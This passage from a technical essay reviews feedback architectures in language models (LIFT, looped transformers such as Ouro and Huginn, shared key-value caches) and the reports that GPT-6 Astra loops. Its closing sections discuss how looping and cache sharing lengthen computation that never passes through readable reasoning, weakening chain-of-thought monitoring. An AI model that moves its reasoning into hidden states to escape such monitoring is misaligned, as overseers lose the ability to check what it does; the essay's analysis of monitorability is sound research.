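At 1 billion parameters, LIFT answered 52.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. An ordinary transformer trained on the same text scored 50.5%. Another, trained with the same amount of computation as LIFT but over 40% more text, scored 51.6%.

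Arithmetic without written reasoning should benefit especially from feedback, because intermediate results have to be carried from one token to the next. LIFT gave the right answers higher probability than the ordinary models did at every size. But at 1 billion parameters the model that only imitated the teacher did slightly better than LIFT, and when a problem had four or more numbers, LIFT's most likely answer was right only about 5% of the time.

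### Where the gains come from

The extra parameters explain little of the improvement. They make up 3% of the largest LIFT model, and when Tirosh and colleagues switch off the feedback but keep these parameters, the model does no better, or only slightly better, than an ordinary transformer. *Turbo Connection* gave its ordinary models larger fine-tuning modules to make the parameter counts comparable.

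The contents of the fed-back state matter. When Tirosh and colleagues kept only the most likely token in each state, a 135-million-parameter LIFT model retained 13% of its improvement in perplexity over an ordinary transformer. It retained 56% with 16 tokens and 86% with 128. This seems to conflict with a control in *Turbo Connection*, where feeding back a similar average of embeddings did not help with arithmetic. But that control used a fixed mixture in which feedback made up only 10% of the input, and it was introduced only during fine-tuning.

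Feedback matters particularly when a model reads a prompt, because the model is not yet generating tokens that could carry information back to its early layers. A LIFT model that reads the prompt without feedback and uses feedback only while writing keeps 37–51% of its gain on the benchmarks. With a second parallel pass over the prompt, it recovers nearly all of the gain. LIFT does equally well without this extra computation if it reads the prompt once, token by token, with feedback. That takes no more arithmetic than a single ordinary pass, although it makes the chain of dependent steps longer.

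Wang and colleagues point out that when a model generates text, each token it writes returns as input and already lengthens this chain of computation, so feedback from deep layers only lets more information through. In the parity test, the model reads a string it did not write, so the links in *Turbo Connection* do make its computation deeper.

#### Training computation

The extra computation during training is a more serious rival explanation. Tirosh and colleagues compared several designs at 135 million parameters, first with 10 billion tokens of text for each model and then with the same amount of computation:

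| Model | Perplexity, same text | Perplexity, same computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIFT | 19.42 | 18.04 |
| Ordinary transformer | 20.30 | 18.02 |
| T²MLR | 19.92 | 19.92 |
| Adapted full-bandwidth transformer | 20.40 | 18.58 |

Given the same amount of computation, the ordinary transformer matched LIFT and beat the two designs that use repeated passes. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the full-bandwidth design. Its code was not yet public, so Tirosh and colleagues wrote their own version, which lacked the original's optimiser and one of its stabilising measures, and tested it in a much smaller model.

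*Attention Latent Feedback* gives a more favourable estimate. Its training takes about 25% more computation, but an ordinary model of the same size needs 38% more text to reach the same loss, so feedback reaches that loss with about 10% less computation. This advantage largely disappears if developers can use the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model instead. Feedback therefore looks more useful when text or model size is limited than as a way to reduce computation.

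#### The teacher

LIFT does beat ordinary models with the same computation in the main comparison, but almost all of that advantage depends on the teacher. Tirosh and colleagues tried four ways to spend the additional forward pass at 135 million parameters, and compared the resulting perplexity with that of an ordinary transformer that spent the computation on more text:

| Use of the additional pass | Improvement in perplexity |
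| --- | --- |
| The teacher's states as inputs and as targets (LIFT) | 0.47 |
| The model's own states as inputs, no teacher | 0.01 |
| The teacher's states as inputs only | −0.19 |
| The teacher's states as targets only, no feedback | −0.77 |

Adding feedback without a teacher improves the model barely enough to justify the extra computation, and adding only a teacher doesn't improve it enough. Using both works because the model gets informative states from the beginning and also learns to produce similar ones.

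These comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher, which was the same size as the LIFT model and was trained on twice as much text. The teacher also has a lower perplexity than LIFT at all three sizes. LIFT therefore saves computation only if a suitable teacher already exists, as it often does now that many language models are freely available. The teacher does not have to be strong. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the largest LIFT model reached a perplexity of 18.85, no better than the 18.81 it reached with a teacher of its own size.

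#### What remains a proposal

*Turbo Connection* suggests building its links into a model from the start, but its experiments only fine-tune existing models. Wang and colleagues found that feedback often shortened the reasoning a model wrote before its answer, presumably because the model could carry some intermediate results in its hidden state. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. They suspect that the example texts taught the model to write everything out again. They suggest training on reasoning that the model produces with feedback, but have not tried it.

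They also describe ways to combine feedback with reinforcement learning, the usual method for training models to reason, but have not tested them in training. Combining the two is difficult because reinforcement learning often requires recalculating how likely the current model is to write a given text. With feedback, that likelihood depends on hidden states that the text doesn't contain, so the model has to reconstruct them token by token or approximate them.

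### Whether deep states revise shallow ones

Better predictions do not show that a high-level representation has changed a low-level one. In the $S_5$ task, for example, LIFT feeds back the current order of the objects, and the next shuffle updates it. The order does not change how the model represents the shuffle.

LIFT could nevertheless support something close to the WORK example. Suppose the text reads "She took the train to wor#". The prediction made at "to" might favour "work", and it reaches the first layer together with the first fragment of the damaged word. The first layer therefore receives both an expectation based on meaning and evidence from the text, as in the predictive coding scheme of Rao and Ballard. An ordinary transformer cannot pass its predictions back to the first layer while it reads a text.

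Wang and colleagues have shown that deep information reaches shallow layers in their design. They used artificial sequences whose first tokens determine a property of the whole sequence, and trained probes to read this property at the last token. In shallow layers, the probes were much more accurate with feedback over the last few tokens than without it. But this would also happen if the shallow layers merely carried a copy of the deep state just fed in at the input.

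In *Attention Latent Feedback*, the learned weights show that each part of the network relies mostly on outputs from its own depth and the next three parts above it, a span of about two layers. A version that always reads the four nearest outputs retained 89–94% of the improvement in loss. This is closer to the 1981 model, in which words act on letters one level down, than to a direct connection from the top of the network to the bottom. But two neighbouring layers may well represent the same level. The design also adds the top state to the embedding, and this path alone produced 77% of the improvement in the smallest model.

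No published study appears to have tested whether feedback in any of these models changes how they represent a damaged word. LIFT would be convenient for a first test because its states are lists of words with probabilities. An experimenter could raise the probability of "word" and lower that of "work" without changing the text, then check whether a letter probe's prediction at "wor#" shifts from K towards D. The main difficulty is that token embeddings already contain some information about spelling, so the probe could detect the D in the fed-back state itself. As with a steering vector, freezing the layers in between would test for this.

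## Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it predicts the next token, so the output of deep layers returns to shallower ones at the same token rather than at a later one. Experiments show that, for at least some two-step questions, the result of one loop can change what the same layers compute in the next. It is less clear whether a higher level of representation ever changes a lower one this way.

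### How the design works

Most looped language models have three parts:

1. Opening layers run once and turn the token embeddings into a first representation of the text.
2. A shared block of layers runs several times. Each run starts from the state that the previous run produced, combined with the output of the opening layers.
3. Closing layers run once and turn the final state into a prediction.

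If $x$ stands for the embeddings and $z_t$ for the state after $t$ loops, then

$$e = P(x), \qquad z_{t+1} = R\big(W(z_t, e)\big), \qquad \text{prediction} = C(z_T)$$

$P$, $R$ and $C$ are the three parts, $W$ combines the state with $e$, and $T$ is the number of loops. The model receives $e$ repeatedly, which researchers call input injection. The first state $z_0$ is often random noise, since the model receives the text through $e$.

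Some models, such as Ouro, consist only of the shared block. The embeddings enter only on the first pass through the block, so later passes get information about the text only from the state. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls these models "carry loops" and those with input injection "re-read loops". In the WORK example, a re-read loop receives the smudged letter again on every pass, along with the previous pass's result for the word, while a carry loop has only the information about the letter that remains in its state.

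### From the Universal Transformer to the models of 2026

The Universal Transformer (2018) applies a single layer repeatedly. In one version, the number of repetitions varies by token. According to Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, a small trained function gives each token a halting probability after each step, and a token stops once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, later shared weights across layers to save memory and used a fixed number of repetitions.

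Geiping and colleagues applied the idea to larger language models in 2025 with Huginn, and ByteDance released Ouro the same year. Other researchers have converted ordinary models, including a version of Llama, into looped ones. Most models with input injection vary the number of loops at random during training, so the table gives the average number for those models.

| Model | Parameters | Opening, shared and closing layers | Loops in training | Layer runs per token |
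| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B (2025) | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B (2025) | 2.6 billion | 0, 48, 0 | 4 | 192 |
| Converted Llama (2025) | 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 200 |
| Parcae 1.3B (2026) | 1.3 billion | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 3 billion | 0, 22, 0 | 2 | 44 |
| Huginn-style mixture of experts (2026) | 8 billion, 0.8 billion active | 8, 12, 8 | 8 | 112 |

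The last model comes from Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many alternative feedforward parts and uses only a few of them for each token. (According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also loops its layers, which OpenAI has not confirmed.)

Looping saves memory but not computation. Nanbeige runs 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers but requires storing only half as many layer weights.

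If feedback within a token gave a model a new ability, a looped model should do better than an ordinary stack that runs as many layers. The evidence is mixed. *Looped Transformers* reports that a 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for 24 separate layers. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Huang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter looped model with a 32-billion-parameter stack of 112 separate layers. The looped model did better on two of ten benchmarks, equally well on one and worse on seven. Since the stack had four times as many parameters, the comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of size. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary one of the same size on all 12 benchmarks, but it also did more computation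 per token.

Huang and colleagues also tested design changes one at a time in models with 730 million parameters. Adding separate opening and closing layers raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Adding input injection next helped most on tasks that depend on details of the prompt, such as writing a program to a specification, but lowered the MATH-500 score to 29.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that in mathematics the state has to move away from the input as intermediate results accumulate, while input injection keeps pulling it back toward the input.

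### Loops that settle into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, the converted Llama and a 770-million-parameter Parcae model for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. They measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop. The distance shrank quickly in three of the models, but Ouro's states kept drifting.

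A state that a loop leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. The loop as a whole can reach a fixed point even though each of its layers still changes the state. Suppose that a block has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and that running both turns the state $x$ back into $x$. If $y = B_1(x)$, then

$$B_2(y) = x, \qquad B_1(B_2(y)) = B_1(x) = y$$

The state after the first layer is then always $y$, and after the second it is always $x$. With more layers, the state goes through a longer cycle. Blayney and colleagues found such constant cycles in all the models except Ouro. In Huginn, the states of only about 0.02% of tokens behaved differently, such as by oscillating over several loops. This figure depends on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

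When the states repeat, attention must repeat too, because each layer computes its queries and keys from its input with the same weights in every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern can change from one loop to the next only in proportion to the change in the layer's input. In their measurements, each layer's pattern closely resembled its pattern in other loops, even in Ouro during the first eight loops.

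Input injection seems to be the main reason why states settle. A loop with a single number shows why:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If $a$ is 1, the state grows by 1 in every loop and never settles. In a real model $a$ is a matrix, and for the state to settle, the matrix's spectral radius, which describes how much it stretches a state over many repetitions, has to be below 1. In the converted Llama it is 0.48. The calculation leaves out the nonlinear parts of the block and does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state in a different way. But in untrained 12-layer models, every variant without input injection was unstable, and Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with input injection.

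Stability matters when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with up to 16 loops and set the spectral radius by hand. With a radius of 0.25, the predictions stayed about equally good when they added more loops. With a radius of 1, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) are designed to loop until the state hardly changes, rather than a set number of times.

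### The same stages in every loop

In an ordinary transformer, early, middle and late layers tend to do different kinds of work. Blayney and colleagues used three measures to test whether a looped model spreads these stages over all its loops or repeats them in each one. The first is how widely a layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. With $\alpha_{ij}$ as the attention weight of position $i$ on position $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, they define

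$$\text{Mixing Score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{-\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\log \alpha_{ij}}{\log i}$$

The first measure is how evenly attention is spread. It is 0 if every position attends to a single token and 1 if attention is spread evenly. The second and third measures are how accurately a linear probe and the logit lens, respectively, can answer multiple-choice questions from a layer's state.

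The models repeat the stages in each loop. Ouro's mixing scores change within each loop much as those of Llama models do over their whole depth, even though ByteDance trained Ouro from scratch as a looped model. Parcae resembles an otherwise similar model trained with a single loop. The converted Llama kept the stages of the original, with the first in its opening layers, the middle ones repeated in the looped block, and the last in its closing layers. Huginn's mixing scores don't match those of any known ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to Huginn normalising the state at every layer.

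In general, the probes did best around the middle of a loop, while the logit lens improved towards the end. The change between loops is clearest in Ouro, where the accuracy of the logit lens falls at the start of the later loops before rising again. Ouro's early layers receive a state that is almost a finished prediction and turn it back into something less like one. Late-stage content therefore re-enters early-stage layers. It arrives in the format of a prediction because Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every loop.

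Wang and Reid followed a single concept from one loop to the next in Ouro. They gave the model the text "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and looked for "Italy", which the text does not mention. The concept appeared in the middle layers of the second loop and again in the middle layers of the third. A linear map based on the model's own computation could carry the concept from the middle of a loop to its end, but not into the next loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into a token-like state, from which the next loop rebuilds the concept. In Huginn, which makes no predictions between loops, the concept persists across all 16 loops because the model keeps recomputing it from the re-injected input.

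### Whether late results change what the layers compute

A layer can do the same kind of work in every loop and still produce different results, because its input has changed. Even a loop that has settled can contain top-down influence. The three-number WORK network never settled because nothing in it restrained growth. Suppose that the letter evidence of 0.5 now enters again in every loop, as in a model with input injection, and replaces the old letter values instead of being added to them:

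$$k_{t+1} = 0.5 + 0.2\,w_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = 0.5 - 0.2\,w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = 0.4\,k_t$$

K starts at 0.5, rises to 0.54 in the second loop and settles at about 0.543, while R settles at 0.457. After that, every loop does the same arithmetic, but K is above 0.5 only because the word supports it. The constant cycles that Blayney and colleagues found are therefore compatible with top-down influence, and only an intervention can reveal that influence.

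Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, intervened in both Ouro models. Their prompts described four people, four boxes and four colours in lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". The models had to choose among the four colours to answer two-step questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" After one loop, they nearly always identified which box Bob had, or what was in box D, but the smaller model answered only 58% of the two-step questions correctly, and the larger one 65%. After three loops, they reached 94% and 99.5%.

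The query at the last position determines what a layer looks for in the text. When Mu and Wang held these queries at their first-loop values during the later loops, the whole improvement disappeared. They also did the reverse and inserted the queries from loop 3 into loop 1, without changing the keys and values at earlier positions. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong after the first loop and right after the third:

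| Queries inserted into loop 1 | Ouro 1.4B, errors corrected | Ouro 2.6B, errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From loop 3, same question | 90% | 97% |
| From loop 3, another question | 24% | 21% |

With four colours to choose from, the second row is about what guessing would give.

Mu and Wang tested what the late queries contain by taking them from one prompt and inserting them into a second prompt, in which the same person had a different box. In 45–48% of cases, the model looked up the box from the first prompt and gave the colour that the second prompt listed for it. It gave the first prompt's answer in only 8–13%. The queries therefore seem to carry the intermediate result, which box to look up, more than the final answer. In the larger model, however, about 35% of answers followed the position of a line in the text, so the queries may partly encode that position instead of the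 box.

These experiments are good evidence that what Ouro computes in one loop changes its layers' attention queries in another. The effect was much weaker with questions about real text, where the inserted queries corrected about a third of the larger model's errors, compared with about a fifth for queries from another question, and did not help the smaller model. Mu and Wang also replaced the queries in all layers at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the early layers. The experiments do not yet show a higher level of representation changing a lower one, because a box is no more abstract than a colour.

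Huang and colleagues found a different sign that layers do not simply repeat themselves. In their mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends every token to two of 25 feedforward parts, and the selection varies from loop to loop. When they forced loops 2 to 8 to use the parts selected in loop 1, accuracy fell on all six tasks they tried. Some of this variation could be fixed for each loop rather than depend on the results of earlier loops. Olszowiec and colleagues observed such a fixed pattern in the attention heads of Ouro's last layer, which kept their roles and changed slightly from loop to loop in nearly the same way for every prompt. The tokens that received attention could still change a great deal. When a prompt stated the answer to a question, the attention from Ouro 1.4B's last token to that answer increased sixteenfold within two loops.

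The later loops do not seem necessary for most tokens. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, 76–89% of the generated tokens were already the model's first choice after one loop and stayed so. In Huginn, only 33% of tokens were settled after one loop, and 90% after 8 to 11. The models switched to another token about as often on harder mathematical problems as on easier ones, which agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found for the depth of ordinary transformers.

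Wang and Reid's experiments also show how long a changed state has influence. When they edited a concept in one of Ouro's loops, later loops tended to restore the original, so they had to repeat the edit in every remaining loop. In Huginn, edits worked only within about two loops of the state they were meant to change. Testing the WORK example in a looped model would therefore require holding the replacement word in place throughout.

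### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Unlike Ouro and Huginn, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025 has two separate modules for higher and lower levels, inspired by the way parts of the brain work on different timescales. It has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles such as Sudoku instead of writing text. A fast module updates its state several times while a slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the result, and the fast module starts again. Every fast update receives the slow module's state, so the design includes a path from the slow module to the fast one.

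The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, tested which parts of HRM mattered. HRM did almost as well when an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced its two modules. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its own answer. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that the fast module alone matches HRM on Sudoku. A successor called TRM uses one small network for both states and has only 7 million parameters, yet it solves 74.7% of a difficult set of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. However, TRM's developers found that two states worked better than one, so the hierarchy may still be of some use.

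Huang and colleagues tested the idea in a language model. One shared block alternated between updating a slow state and a fast one, in two rounds, each with three fast updates and one slow update. They compared this with a single-state model of the same size, trained on the same text and running the block the same number of times. The two-state model scored more than a point higher on three benchmarks and more than a point lower on three others. The largest change was on MATH-500, where the score fell from 29.2% to 22.0%. They had not finished testing a version with separate modules for the two states.

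The design makes one state change less often than the other, but it doesn't require the slower state to represent anything more abstract. So even if this hierarchy helped, it might not be a hierarchy of levels of representation.

### Latent overthinking

Running a loop more times can correct an early mistake, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They retrained TRM on difficult Sudoku puzzles and let it run for 72 rounds of 26 layers each. It solved the most puzzles, 62.2%, after 18 rounds, and only 58.1% after all 72.

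The decline came from TRM overwriting correct answers. Of the empty cells that it had filled in correctly by round 36, it changed 20.9% to a wrong number at least once in the remaining rounds. It also lost 19.7% of its complete solutions within 36 rounds of finding them. Its state almost stopped changing after it solved a puzzle, but then started changing again.

In TRM, each round replaces the old state completely. Li and colleagues let the model move only part of the way towards the new one:

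$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the block's new output. The step size $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how highly the model scores the new output compared with what it has accumulated. If $\gamma_t$ is 0.1, the state keeps 90% of its old value. Among the puzzles that both models had solved, the model with this change kept every solution for at least 36 rounds. The complete system solves 97.9% of the puzzles.

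Ouro shows a similar pattern, although a language model may behave quite differently from a 7-million-parameter Sudoku solver. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, two more than in training, and checked after each loop how well it predicted the next token of a mathematics prompt. Ouro 1.4B did best after three or four loops, and its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by the sixth. Versions of Ouro that ByteDance had tuned for reasoning usually did best after the first or second loop. In the smaller of these, looping changed 9.1% of the predictions from correct to wrong and only 7.0% from wrong to correct. However, predicting the words of a prompt is different from solving the problem, and the tuning may simply have made the model worse at predicting prompts. Huginn's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops and never fell.

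Harmful top-down influence could overwrite a correct result, for example if a wrong guess about a word changed a letter that the model had read correctly. But neither study traces the errors it reports to a particular level of representation.

### Sharing the key-value cache across loops

The path from deep to shallow layers described so far stays within one token. Whether a looped model also has such a path between tokens depends on its key-value cache. In the usual design, each loop has its own cache. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) explains that a layer in loop $r$ then reads only the keys and values that the same layer computed in loop $r$ at earlier tokens. The first loop at a new token therefore cannot read from the later loops of earlier tokens. With ten loops per token, the longest chain of computation is ten loops, however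 long the text is.

Separate caches take up a lot of memory, since a model with four loops stores four sets of keys and values for each layer. This has led developers to share the cache across loops. Huginn can run with a fixed number of cache slots, which the loops use in turn. Suppose that it runs ten loops for each token but has only five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill slots 1 to 5, loop 6 then overwrites slot 1, loop 7 overwrites slot 2, and so on. If the model writes three tokens, A, B and C, information can take this route:

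1. At A, loop 6 stores its keys and values in slot 1, where they replace those of loop 1.
2. At B, loop 1 reads slot 1 and so receives what A's loop 6 computed.
3. B's state goes through loops 2 to 6, and loop 6 stores its keys and values in slot 1.
4. At C, loop 1 reads slot 1 and builds on B's loop 6, which built on A's loop 6.

Each new token extends the chain by five loops. After $n$ tokens, the longest chain has

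$$10 + 5(n-1)$$

loops, or 505 for 100 tokens. Huginn's block has four layers, so this is a chain of 2,020 layer runs, compared with 40 if every loop has its own cache. None of it has to pass through the written text. Geiping and colleagues themselves noted that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

The effect depends on which loop's keys and values the model keeps:

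| Cache design, with ten loops per token | What loop 1 reads from earlier tokens | Longest chain after 100 tokens, without the token channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate cache for each loop | Loop 1 | 10 loops |
| Only the first loop's cache | Loop 1 | 10 loops |
| Five slots used in turn | Loop 6 | 505 loops |
| Only the last loop's cache | Loop 10 | 901 loops |

Reusing the first loop's cache in later loops saves memory but does not give shallow layers access to the output of deeper ones. *LoopKV* (2026) lists several cache-sharing designs, including the Parallel Loop Transformer, which reuses the first loop's keys and values in every loop. A related model in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) also keeps a separate cache for each loop, covering only the latest 64 tokens. With five loops and a text of 4,096 tokens, its total cache is 4.7 times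 smaller than usual. Nanbeige's developers found that a shared cache halved the memory, but they released the version with separate caches because it performed better.

The long chains also form only while a model generates text. During training, and usually when it processes a prompt, the model finishes loop 1 at all positions before it starts loop 2, so loop 1 cannot read anything from loop 6. A model trained this way has had no chance to learn to use that path.

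Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, examined when a model can nevertheless cope with a cache that contains only the last loop's keys and values. This change barely affects Huginn's score on GSM8K, but Ouro's score collapses. They explain the difference by fixed points. Let $f$ be one loop at the current token, $C^r$ what earlier tokens stored in loop $r$, and $C^*$ the values that $C^r$ approaches. Separate and shared caches then give two different sequences of states:

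$$h^{r+1} = f(h^r;\, C^r), \qquad \tilde{h}^{r+1} = f(\tilde{h}^r;\, C^*)$$

If every loop shrinks the difference between any two states by at least some fixed proportion, and $f$ responds smoothly to changes in the cache, both sequences converge to the same fixed point. Huginn's states approach fixed points, but Ouro's do not. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in models they trained themselves. Sharing the cache lowered GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops. Models trained with varying numbers of loops lost very little on average.

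However, *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that Parcae 1.3B still settles when it uses a shared cache, but at a different fixed point, and its output gets worse.

When sharing is harmless for the reason Huang and colleagues give, the model reaches nearly the same state without the deep-to-shallow path. A chain of 505 loops is therefore an upper limit on how deep the computation could become, and a model that has only been adapted to a smaller cache may use almost none of that depth. A model trained while it generates text with a shared cache could learn to use the path.

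## What is known about feedback in deployed models

A loop or a shared cache is easy to find in published code, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the code and weights of their leading models private. For those models, outsiders depend on company statements and press reports. Several smaller looped models are open to inspection.

### Looped models with public weights

Nanbeige4.2-3B came out in July 2026. Its developers trained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, according to Raschka. The model runs its 22 layers twice for each token, which gives it 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 links from a deeper layer to a shallower one that an ordinary 22-layer stack lacks.

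Each token goes back this way only once. Because each pass has its own cache, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through the written text is 44 layer runs, however long the text is. Raschka reports that the developers found more passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

A model's published code can also differ from its description. Ouro's released code computes all four passes before a learned gate selects which one supplies the output. Easy tokens therefore take as many passes as hard ones, although the gate suggests they would take fewer. In Huginn, the user sets the number of loops. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, mostly level off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming scores improve with more.

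Larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops. An AI-written literature summary in the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) lists Loopie, released in July with 20 billion parameters and two loops, as the largest looped model so far. In September, a study called SMELT tested looped models with up to 54 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, that ran the middle half of their layers twice. The researchers roughly matched these models to ordinary ones in computation per token, parameter count and cache size, and estimate that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 6.8–18%. A saving of that size would give a company a reason to loop a large model even if it had no interest in feedback.

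### The reports on GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth (*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*). *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) says the technique applies to only a portion of the model. The Information also compared the design to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible. The story drew attention because developers read that reasoning to check what a model is doing, and they have less to read when the model does more of its computation in internal states.

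Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours in a statement that Raschka quotes. He wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused but did not confirm or deny that Astra loops.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni made similar statements. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Pachocki also signed, describes chain of thought as the only way for information to get from later layers to earlier ones. That is true of an ordinary transformer, but a looped Astra would be an exception.

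Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the extent of looping in Astra, which goes further than the published statement and would imply that the model loops. But Pachocki's quoted words don't mention loops, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* attributes the point about limits to The Information. About a week after the release, Raschka considered a looped design highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

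OpenAI's publications do not settle the question. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes data filtering and reinforcement learning but gives no number of layers or loops. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later, but his essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (2026), contains no such details, and no confirmation or denial appears to have been made public since.

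Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the depth of their current leading models. The open-source project OpenMythos implements Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a looped transformer with opening layers, a shared block and closing layers. According to its disclaimer, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the design is based only on public research and speculation and has no connection to Anthropic, so it is not evidence of how Mythos works. Lindsey and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku as a one-way stack of layers, but that model dates from 2024.

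### What the depth statement leaves open

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki's statement gives a ratio without a number. Suppose that GPT-4 has 100 layers and that depth means the number of layer runs per token. Astra would then have between 50 and 200, and all of these designs would fit:

| Design | Layer runs per token | Deep-to-shallow path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 separate layers, run once | 200 | None |
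| 100 layers, run twice | 200 | Within a token |
| 50 layers, run four times | 200 | Within a token |
| 20 opening layers, 20 shared layers run eight times, 20 closing layers | 200 | Within a token |
| 100 separate layers, with the top state fed to the next token | 100 | To later tokens |

The statement would rule out running all 100 layers 32 times, for a total of 3,200 layer runs. Raschka points out that it also fits an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4, so it does not show whether Astra loops at all.

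*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops, assuming that its stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep. Four loops through 50 layers would reach the limit of 200, and three loops through 65 layers would come close. But OpenAI may use less depth than the statement allows, and two loops, as in Nanbeige and Loopie, would fit the statement just as well.

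Pachocki also did not define depth. Counts of Gemma 3 1B's depth by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Redwood Research differ by more than a factor of two. OpenAI presumably counted both of its models the same way, but the ratio of their depths could still depend on the counting method, because some designs contain long series of trivial operations.

It is also unclear whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole text. Depth per token is the more natural reading, because every written token lengthens the chain, and a comparison over whole texts would mean little unless the texts were equally long. But a limit per token does not restrict paths between tokens, such as the long chains that Huginn's shared cache slots allow. Astra could have a similar cache and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth per token.

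If Pachocki meant opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable tokens, his statement excludes this. He was responding to worries about hidden computation, so leaving out such a chain would have been seriously misleading. A shared cache of this kind is therefore less likely, but only a description of the cache could rule it out.

The number of loops might also be adjustable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that the statement would fit a model that currently runs few loops but that OpenAI could easily set to run more. Huginn can be adjusted this way, but Ouro's predictions got worse when researchers ran it for more loops than in training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the two models Astra would resemble if it loops.

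### Long calculations without written reasoning

Some outsiders have looked for signs of feedback in what Astra can do. One test, LatentMathBench, consists of randomly generated chains of small calculations. In one example, the variables start at a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and each line then changes one of them:

1. b = b − d, which makes b 6
2. d = a + 1, which makes d 9
3. b = b − c, which makes b 4
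4. c = d − b, which makes c 5.

After more such lines, the model must give one variable's final value as a single number. The prompt does not contain the intermediate results, but each line ends with a comment such as "b is now ..." to encourage the model to work out the value as it reads. The test's author told the models not to reason in writing and checked that they used no reasoning tokens.

Astra solved half of the problems at a length about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The same comparison with Claude Fable was not possible because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

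The author then noticed that Astra could predict the results of some long but simple problems without doing all the steps. Division, for example, can make earlier steps irrelevant, because dividing a small positive number by a larger one and rounding down gives 0 whatever the exact numbers are. The author therefore made two new versions of the problems. One only swaps the values of variables, much like the task of tracking shuffled cups. The other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. All models did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled problems about three times as long as the other models could.

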